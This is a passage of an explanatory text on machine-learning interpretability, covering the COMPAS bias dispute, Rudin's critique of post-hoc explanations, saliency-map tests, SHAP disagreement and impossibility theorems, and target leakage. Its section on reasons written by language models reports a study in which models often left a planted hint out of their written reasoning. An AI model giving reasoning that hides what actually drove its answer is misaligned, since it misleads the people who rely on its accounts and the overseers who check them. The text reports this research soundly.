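In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, and matched them to public arrest records. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything from 5 upward as higher risk. For 7,214 people they had at least two years of later records. The results for black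 and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the unequal errors in the third and fourth rows. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now trading as equivant), rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argues that the score was fair because a higher-risk rating meant a similar chance of rearrest in both groups, as the last row shows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right by their own measures, and that the measures can't all be equal across the groups when one has a higher rate of rearrest.

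The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that is rearrested, *t* the share of those people whom the score rated higher risk, and *v* the share of higher-risk ratings that prove correct. The share of people wrongly rated higher risk, among those not rearrested, is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t.$$

If a score had *v* = 60% and *t* = 70% in both groups, the groups' error rates would still differ at Broward County's rearrest rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, the score would wrongly rate 49% of black defendants and 30% of white defendants as higher risk.

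Calculating these error rates doesn't require knowing how COMPAS works, so Rudin's argument about explanations does not affect them. She criticizes ProPublica's second analysis, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The regression used each defendant's race, sex, age band, number of prior offenses, type of charge and later rearrest to predict whether COMPAS gave them a higher-risk score. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score when the other factors were equal.

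The 45% figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, charged with a felony and not rearrested. The published coefficients imply that his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With five prior offenses, the chances are 45.5% and 57.4%, a relative difference of 26%.

### Whether COMPAS depends on race

Rudin treats ProPublica's regression as an explanation model that uses race, although COMPAS may not. The COMPAS questionnaire does not ask about race, as ProPublica reported in "Machine Bias". A regression can still give race a large coefficient if it models another feature badly and race is correlated with that feature.

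Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that age was the badly handled feature. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the COMPAS violence score is a weighted sum of a person's age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which cover violent history, work and education, and failures to comply with court supervision. Only the two ages can lower the score. Someone with no criminal history and the least risky answers should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. When everyone's score is plotted against age, the bottom edge of the points shows how much age contributes.

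In the Broward County data this edge bends, although the guide's formula implies a straight line. The violence score falls by about 0.205 points a year until age 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until 48, and by 0.026 after that. ProPublica used only three age bands, so its regression treated defendants aged 19 and 24 as equally old. On the reconstructed curve their scores differ by 0.71 points, more than the drop between 35 and 45. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger. If they were also younger within each band, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race. An earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age, and the journal article corrects this to the three bands.

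Rudin and her coauthors then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of each score, with and without race as a feature. Race helped only a little. In their most accurate models of the general score, it reduced the typical error from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

They call this a hypothesis because only the company can check it. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse. Their reconstruction also only approximates a black box, so by Rudin's own standard it can't establish which features COMPAS uses. It does support the narrower point that if models with and without race fit the scores almost equally well, a good fit from a model that includes race doesn't prove that COMPAS relies on race.

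Two related studies add only limited evidence. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), calculated upper and lower limits on how much any fairly accurate model of the COMPAS score could rely on race and sex. They found that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This result assumes that the models they searched include one that relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) reports accurate models that do not use race for the same defendants, but those models predict rearrest rather than the COMPAS score, so they are only indirect evidence about how COMPAS works.

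Northpointe's response partly supported the reconstruction. In their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company as calling the guide's formula "clearly informal" and saying that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. They took this as a sign that age does enter nonlinearly. Northpointe also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer, which weakens their earlier suggestion that COMPAS hardly depends on criminal history.

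### What remains disputed

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters were looking for a relationship between race and high scores after controlling for other factors. They never claimed to have copied the formula. On this reading, the regression is a summary of predictions, which Rudin considers legitimate. The criticism of the age bands still matters, because controlling for age too coarsely could exaggerate the racial gap.

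Rudin suggests that the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp had already identified the flaw she describes, but the five criticisms they list in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) are different from that flaw. For example, they object that ProPublica studied people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed the scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided. They also object that ProPublica mistook a difference in average scores for bias. They tested whether a rating meant the same risk for black and white defendants. Among defendants rated high-risk, 73% of white and 75% of black defendants were rearrested. Among those rated low-risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were. These results are evidence about what the scores predict, but they don't show how COMPAS produces them.

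Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, applied causal methods to ProPublica's data and concluded that race causes higher COMPAS scores. This could be true even if the formula ignores race, because race may affect a person's arrests and employment, and COMPAS uses information about both. Their conclusion rests on a dataset that lacks many of the COMPAS questionnaire answers.

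Nobody outside the company can say how much weight COMPAS gives to answers that act as proxies for race, because the formula is secret. Rudin herself thinks people could understand it if they saw it. If a complicated model were open to inspection, an analyst could change one input and see how the output changed. The COMPAS dispute is therefore better evidence for disclosing models than for replacing complicated ones with simple ones.

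### Whether a bad explanation discredits the model

Rudin's argument ends by moving from distrust of an explanation to distrust of the black box. This step follows only if the explanation was the reason for trusting the black box. People can also trust a tool because it has performed well in tests. Durán and Jongsma took this position on medical AI in 2021, and Hatherley and colleagues draw on them when they say that information about a system's reliability can help a doctor justify accepting or overriding its output.

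This is a good reply if the tests resemble the conditions of use, but Rudin gives an example in which they might not. Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for reading chest x-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's anatomy. Test images from the same hospitals would contain the same clue, so the network could score well and then fail in a hospital with different equipment.

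Rudin adds that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". This is a significant concession to post-hoc explanation. A developer who sees a suspicious explanation can test it on the model, so explanations don't have to be right every time to be useful. A defendant who receives one explanation and can't run the model is much less able to check it.

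Rudin's remedy also requires a readable model that works well enough for the task. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box, a claim that depends on evidence about accuracy. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts her criticism of explanations but argues that large language models have removed the choice of a readable model in many fields, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. He proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a readable diagram of probabilities that experts draw up in advance, which then does the reasoning. He acknowledges that translating between the two remains unsolved.

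### Combining a score with outside facts

Judges often know things that are not in the database, and Rudin argues that they can't combine this knowledge with a black-box score. COMPAS, for instance, does not count the current charge. In the Broward County data, one defendant charged with kidnapping had no earlier crimes and received the lowest possible score. Judges are supposed to consider the charge separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

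Even a judge who knows that the score leaves out a relevant fact has trouble adjusting for it. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a new drug treatment program. A judge who can't see how many points the score gives for age or past crimes can't tell how much weight to give the program in comparison. She may then ignore the score or simply follow it, even though it is supposed to be only advisory.

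A readable score would show the judge which facts it already includes, but not how much a treatment program lowers the risk or how much risk justifies detention. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the COMPAS reconstruction, agrees that transparency is important but notes that algorithms only inform these decisions, and that no equation covers the rest of what a judge has to weigh.

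### Errors in the inputs

Rudin's final objection is that complicated models invite clerical mistakes. She says COMPAS needs more than 130 factors and that, if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one in 130 entries is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{130}\approx 0.73,$$

so her "more than half" is correct and even cautious. The later article by Rudin and colleagues goes too far when it says that a 1% error rate could put several mistakes on almost every questionnaire. With 137 questions, the chance of two or more mistakes is about 40%.

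The number of entries is a bigger problem for the argument. In equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company says that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk assessment has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137. The result changes a great deal with the count:

| Entries that affect the score | Chance of at least one error |
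|---|---|
| 130 | 73% |
| 26 | 23% |
| 6 | 6% |

The figure of six is probably too low for this purpose. According to the practitioner's guide, some of the formula's inputs are subscales that each combine several answers, and a mistake in any answer could change the result. So 23% is the most reasonable of the three estimates for the violence score. It still depends on a 1% error rate that Rudin assumed for illustration, and many mistakes would be too small to change a decision.

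Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a mistake on his COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He could not show that it had affected his score because the formula was secret. Rudin and colleagues conclude that people need to see the scoring method as well as the inputs. Publishing the formula would have solved his problem, but the company could also have solved it with a much smaller disclosure, by rerunning the model with the corrected entry and telling him the new score.

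Data-entry errors can also affect simple models. In a California case that Rudin and colleagues describe, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial. A short, public formula leaves fewer places for mistakes and makes them easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. Rudin points out that using a black box with a separate explanation means checking two models instead of one.

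### A defense from medicine

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring accept much of this criticism and still defend post-hoc explanations in medicine. They agree that such explanations only approximate a black box and do not fully solve the black-box problem. But they argue that approximations can help doctors predict how a system will behave, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions to others. They cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also showed them saliency maps. They also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or perform worse, and they call for more research on when explanations help.

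Like Lipton, Hatherley and colleagues compare post-hoc explanations to the reasons that human experts give, and they object to holding software to a higher standard. One of their examples shows the limits of this comparison. A manager rejects an improvement to the company's systems and cites the budget, when he is really worried about his own role. The budget may be a good reason, but if more money arrives, he will still say no. They acknowledge that insincere justifications are an unreliable guide to action.

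A loan applicant who pays off a debt because an unfaithful explanation attributed her rejection to it could be disappointed in the same way. An accuracy test can show whether the radiologist in the experiment gets the help she needs finding lesions. But the applicant needs to know what would change the decision, so the explanation has to be true of the model.

### Why a faithful explanation is not enough to explain the world

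Suppose that an explanation is perfectly faithful and the model's predictions are perfectly reliable. Oh and Jin argue that people still can't conclude from this that the world works the way the model does. They write the relationship as

$$f \leftarrow h^{*} \leftarrow g^{*},$$

where *f* is the real process, *h*\* is the trained model that approximates it, and *g*\* is the explanation that approximates the model. Tests of reliability compare the model's predictions with real outcomes. Tests of faithfulness compare the explanation with the model. Neither compares the model's inner workings with the real process, so better results on both tests would not close the gap.

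For example, a model could predict storms very well from barometer readings, and a faithful explanation would show that it relies on them. The predictions and the explanation would both be accurate, but it would still be wrong to infer that barometers cause storms.

Oh and Jin do not object to relying on a well-tested model for prediction, the use that Durán defends. They also allow that an explanation can suggest how something might work, which is roughly what Sullivan claims for neural networks. But even for that, they require support from outside the model, such as established theory or a way to test the idea by experiment. Without such support, nobody can tell whether a feature matters in the world or only helped prediction in the training data.

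Rudin would probably agree, since she uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. The argument applies equally to the readable models she recommends, as shown by the flu example, where the vaccination coefficient changes sign.

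## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A feature attribution can be correct by its own definition and still not tell a reader how the output would change if one of the features changed. The two-feature model that illustrated SHAP earlier shows the problem. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs 1 only if both are 1. For the case (1, 1), each feature scores 0.375. Compare a second model, which simply adds up points for features *a* and *b*:

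$$f(a,b)=-0.5+0.75a+0.75b.$$

Its average output is also 0.25, its output for (1, 1) is also 1, and each feature again scores 0.75 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.375. The explanations are identical, but the models behave differently as soon as anything changes:

| Input | Model that requires both features | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |

If a lender approved every score above 0.2, a borrower who lost one of the two features would stay approved under the additive model but not under the other.

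Two different models can also produce the same scores for an applicant who starts at (0, 0). Each feature scores −0.125 under the model that requires both features and under the additive model 0.25*a* + 0.25*b*. Changing one feature to 1 raises the additive model's output from 0 to 0.25 but leaves the other model's output at 0. An applicant who learns only that two facts count equally against her can't tell whether correcting one of them will help.

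The ambiguity comes from interactions, which are effects that features have only in combination. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved. In the model that requires both features, each feature contributes 0.25 on its own at (1, 1), and the combination contributes another 0.25, which is split equally to give each feature a total of 0.375. In the additive model, each feature contributes the whole 0.375 on its own.

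*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives an example using a single model, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃, where the features are independent and each averages zero. All three features get the same score at (1, 1, 1), but setting *x*₂ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting *x*₁ to zero lowers it by 1.

Whether these explanations count as faithful depends on the measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures in use and notes that they aren't equivalent. One is to remove the highest-scoring features and see how far the prediction falls. Another is to check that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. SHAP scores do this by construction, so both explanations in the first example pass.

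*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The scores must predict the effects of specified changes to within a stated tolerance, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Gradient methods such as plain saliency maps fail this standard because they describe only tiny changes, and methods that remove or replace features fail it because they run the model on inputs unlike its training data.

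### Randomizing a network's weights

The best-known test of saliency maps is much less demanding. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and checked whether its maps changed. A map that stays the same can't depend on anything the network learned. They first randomized the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, then repeated the test with only one layer randomized at a time. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks that recognized handwritten digits or items of clothing.

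In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels. The weight test gave these results:

| Method | What the map shows | After randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The derivative for each pixel | Map changed |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from one of the network's late layers | Map changed |
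| Guided Backpropagation | The derivative, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | The product of the previous two | Almost no change |
| Gradient × input | The derivative multiplied by the pixel's value | Outline still visible, signs scrambled |
| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives added up between a blank image and the real one | Outline still visible, signs scrambled |

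The last two methods multiply derivatives by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the derivatives are random. In maps of one photograph, the shape of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. They also found that some saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. People who judge maps by eye could therefore approve one that gives no information about the network.

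Later work weakened the case against the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most of the test images contained a single object, so a map that highlights the object is reasonable for a trained network and may be reasonable for an untrained one. They built tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the untrained one. This evidence, mainly example images from a few artificial tasks, refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are generally accurate.

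Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the randomization test. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated noise, so a noisy method scores well. Second, randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers already filter out the surface of a lake, an accurate map should show the lake as dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomizing that layer may barely alter the output.

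Binder and colleagues then used the maps to choose which parts of each image to blur, and measured the effect on the network's output. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient, reversing the 2018 ranking. This test also has a weakness, because blurring the main object will impair almost any competent classifier, so a map could score well just by highlighting the object.

Several methods pass the weight test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that left the derivatives unmodified responded to randomized weights. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) presents maps that pass both this test and a second one, in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new classifier. Passing the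 weight test rules out one serious fault, but it is weak evidence that a map is right because pure noise can also pass.

### When methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give different answers for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost nobody compared the raw scores, because different methods use different scales.

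The researchers turned these descriptions into six measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- They trained a small neural network to predict whether COMPAS had rated a defendant high-risk, using seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants.
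- For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.
- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they can answer different questions. Suppose a linear credit model gives income its largest weight, and an applicant's income is exactly average. The gradient ranks income first, because a change in income would move her score most. SHAP, with the simplifying assumption that features are independent, gives income an attribution of zero, because her income contributes nothing to the difference between her score and the average. The results of Krishna and colleagues fit this interpretation. Across their models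 for tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, while the gradient and gradient × input consistently disagreed.

The greater problem is that users may not know which question they are asking. In a second study, 25 people, about half of them from universities, compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7% of the time it was an option. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition, but neither kind of reason shows which explanation is faithful to the network.

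Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of practitioners lacked a principled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. The figure comes from 14 people who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training objective, so that developers can choose how much the methods agree. This could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

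LIME can also produce different coefficients when run twice on the same case, because it makes its altered copies at random. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, choose the copies that should reduce uncertainty most and report a confidence estimate with each score. Their explanations were more reproducible than those of several earlier variants of LIME. The confidence estimates mainly describe how precisely the method has found the best straight line near the case, not how well a straight line fits the black box there.

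### How the features are recorded

An explanation can also change because someone recorded the same facts differently. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied models that predicted whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, SHAP ranked age as the most important feature. They then grouped ages into 12 bands of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its band. They did not change the model, but age fell from first place to fifth.

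The researchers also retrained the model after each change in how age was recorded. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking (the software counted each category of job, education and so on as a separate feature). Where age had been the top feature, it often dropped by three to five places. When they merged racial categories and retrained the model, race's average score also fell under every grouping they tried.

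The retrained models are weaker evidence against SHAP than the fixed model is. A model that receives only broad age bands has less information about age, so a lower score for age may describe that model accurately. The example with the fixed model is more troubling because the decision rule was the same before and after grouping. Even there, the explanation after grouping described a person whose age had changed slightly.

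Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, found a related problem with duplicated information. Suppose that a dataset records the second feature of the original two-feature model twice, perhaps in different units. The predictions stay the same. If SHAP follows its definition and averages over cases that match the known features, their formulas give these scores for the case where every feature is 1:

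| Feature | Score without the copy | Score with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Second | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Copy of the second | – | 0.167 |

The first feature, which was tied before, now has a clear lead. The two copies' scores add up to only 0.333, less than the original score. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results if a protected feature has a perfect stand-in and only one audit includes that stand-in. A reader of a SHAP chart therefore needs to know which features the analyst counted separately and why.

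These differences can arise by accident, but researchers have also shown that a model's owner can deliberately produce explanations that hide what the model uses.

### Impossibility results

None of these experiments rules out a better rule for reading the scores that would solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that no such rule can be guaranteed to work for a large class of methods and models. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

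The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model behaves as one feature varies within some range around the case. She has two possibilities in mind, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and she sees only the attribution. There are two main assumptions:

1. The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes some values outside the range.
2. The family of models is flexible enough to combine either behavior inside the range with a few straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

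Let *sensitivity* be the lowest rate at which she correctly recognizes rising models, and *specificity* the lowest rate at which she correctly recognizes falling ones, taken over all models in the family. Then for every possible rule,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

In a model with a single feature, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. If the prediction is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the score is 0.2, whatever the slope at that point. Two models can therefore give the same score even if one rises near the case and the other falls, as long as both predict 0.6 there and their predictions elsewhere bring each average to 0.4.

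A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. The theorem shows only that the scores were insufficient grounds for this conclusion, not that it was false.

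This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher when the feature was above or below its original value, and whether the output changed much. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted either result little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance.

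A newer test inside a language model also found that SHAP does poorly at identifying the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 of the model's internal features with the measured effects of changing those features. The scores had a modest correlation of 0.26 with how much a feature mattered. Their correlation with the direction of the effect was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the weights of a simple linear classifier reached 0.41.

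Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than some known rate *L*. To find out whether it moves by at least *ε* when a feature rises by up to *δ*, one can try *n* random values in that range. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}.$$

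With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. This is practical only for someone who can run the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features. The proof has been checked in the programming language Lean. If two blood tests carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. If the hospital retrains its model and gets the other version, a faithful ranking has to reverse, while a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the two versions. Reporting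 a tie avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness. The result doesn't prevent anyone from explaining one fixed model, but it is a reason not to treat that model's ranking as a fact about the disease.

### Questions that attributions can answer

Attributions are exact for some models. If a model is linear and its features are independent, the SHAP score of feature *i* is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *E*[*xᵢ*]), so anyone who knows the average can calculate the weight from the score.

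Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended this to generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. When SHAP uses the shortcut of ignoring correlations between features, it recovers every curve exactly, up to a constant, even if the features are correlated.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. One SHAP score gives the height of the curve at a single point, but not its slope there. An analyst can see the whole curve by plotting many people's scores against their ages, but a person who receives only her own explanation can't.

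Bordt and von Luxburg also show how to separate interactions from individual effects. For the two models at the start of this section, a version of SHAP that reports pairs gives different results at (1, 1):

| Score | Model that requires both features | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Second feature alone | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| The pair together | 0.25 | 0 |

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, had also responded to the problem with a method that detects interactions. Explanations that include interactions can become long, because twenty features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) relied on combinations of many features. Attributions are therefore shortest and most exact for additive models, which people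 can often understand without attributions.

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) compares several explanation methods on models whose correct attributions are known. SHAP came closest to the correct attributions, often by several orders of magnitude, and LIME did poorly. Every method did worse on models with more features and interactions.

Attributions also answer some narrow questions well. SHAP is suited to accounting for the difference between a prediction and the average. A gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in a feature would affect the prediction, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds at this task where SHAP may fail. Developers can also use attributions to find suspicious features to test, as in the newsgroup example.

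### Reasons written by language models

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a list of scores but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

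Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may not describe current systems. The design has an advantage over most tests of attributions because the researchers planted the influence themselves and knew what a faithful explanation had to include. But it can't measure how often models omit influences that nobody planted. A loan officer reading a fluent paragraph about an applicant's finances would have to rerun the model without the suspected influence to find out whether the paragraph left it out.

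## Target leakage in data and in features made from explanations

Even a perfectly faithful explanation is of little use if the model learned from information that nobody will have at the time of the decision. *Leakage in data mining* defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the decision. Let *L* stand for the inputs whose values people know when they decide, *R* for the remaining inputs and *Y* for the label. The inputs leak if knowing *R* as well as *L* changes the odds of the label:

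$$P(Y\mid L,R)\neq P(Y\mid L).$$

An informative feature that people know in time is just a good predictor.

Leakage can also come from the choice of training cases, for example if the same patient has records in both the training data and the test data. The paper recommends a "learn-predict separation" to prevent both problems. Developers tag each piece of data, for instance with the time it was recorded. For each case, they use only inputs that were known by the time of the prediction, and they exclude from training anything that reveals the test labels.

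Target leakage is hard to prevent, even for people who are trying to hide the answers. In the 2011 IJCNN Social Network Challenge, contestants had to predict links in an anonymized social network. The winning team, which included the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, worked out who many of the members were and looked up their real links.

### Leakage, confounding and shortcuts

A hospital wants early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the inputs include antibiotic orders, a model can score well by detecting that a doctor has already started treatment. The order may be in the computer when the model runs, so a check of timestamps might miss the problem. But the warning is meant to help doctors decide on treatment, and the order comes after that decision. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*,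 describe a similar study that used blood-pressure drugs as a feature for predicting high blood pressure. If doctors already know that a patient takes these drugs, they don't need the prediction.

A well-known example about asthma has a different cause. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. Caruana (2017) recounts in *Transparent ML* that one method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often put them in intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner.

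Suppose 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. If all asthmatics receive intensive care, their recorded death rate will be half that of other patients. A hospital that relied on those records to give asthmatics ordinary care would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%. Researchers usually call this confounding by treatment, although strictly the treatment is a consequence of the asthma and not a separate cause.

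Asthma is not a leak, because doctors know about it when the patient arrives. The model correctly predicts what happens under the old treatment policy, but the doctor needs to know what would happen under a different one. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) notes that a model gains test accuracy by learning this pattern. He considers such a model good for a health insurer, which wants to forecast outcomes under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A readable model had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk.

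The word "portable" in chest x-rays is an example of a shortcut. A neural network used it to identify the type of scanner. Sicker patients may be more likely to have a portable scan, so the word helps predict pneumonia, and it is in the image from the start. But the relationship depends on how a particular hospital works. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 x-rays from three hospital systems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on one collection of x-rays lost half their predictive performance on another. Models trained on x-rays from a single region had the same problem.

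| | Antibiotic order | Asthma | Scanner mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known when the decision is made? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When does the pattern fail? | Before treatment starts | When treatment changes | When scanning practice changes |
| Useful test | Count only predictions made before treatment | Study what treatment does | Test at other hospitals |

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage more broadly. Their definition includes the x-ray case, because test images from the same hospital make the model look better than it is. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because deleting every input recorded too late would remove the antibiotic order but not the scanner mark or the asthma.

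### How many studies leakage affects

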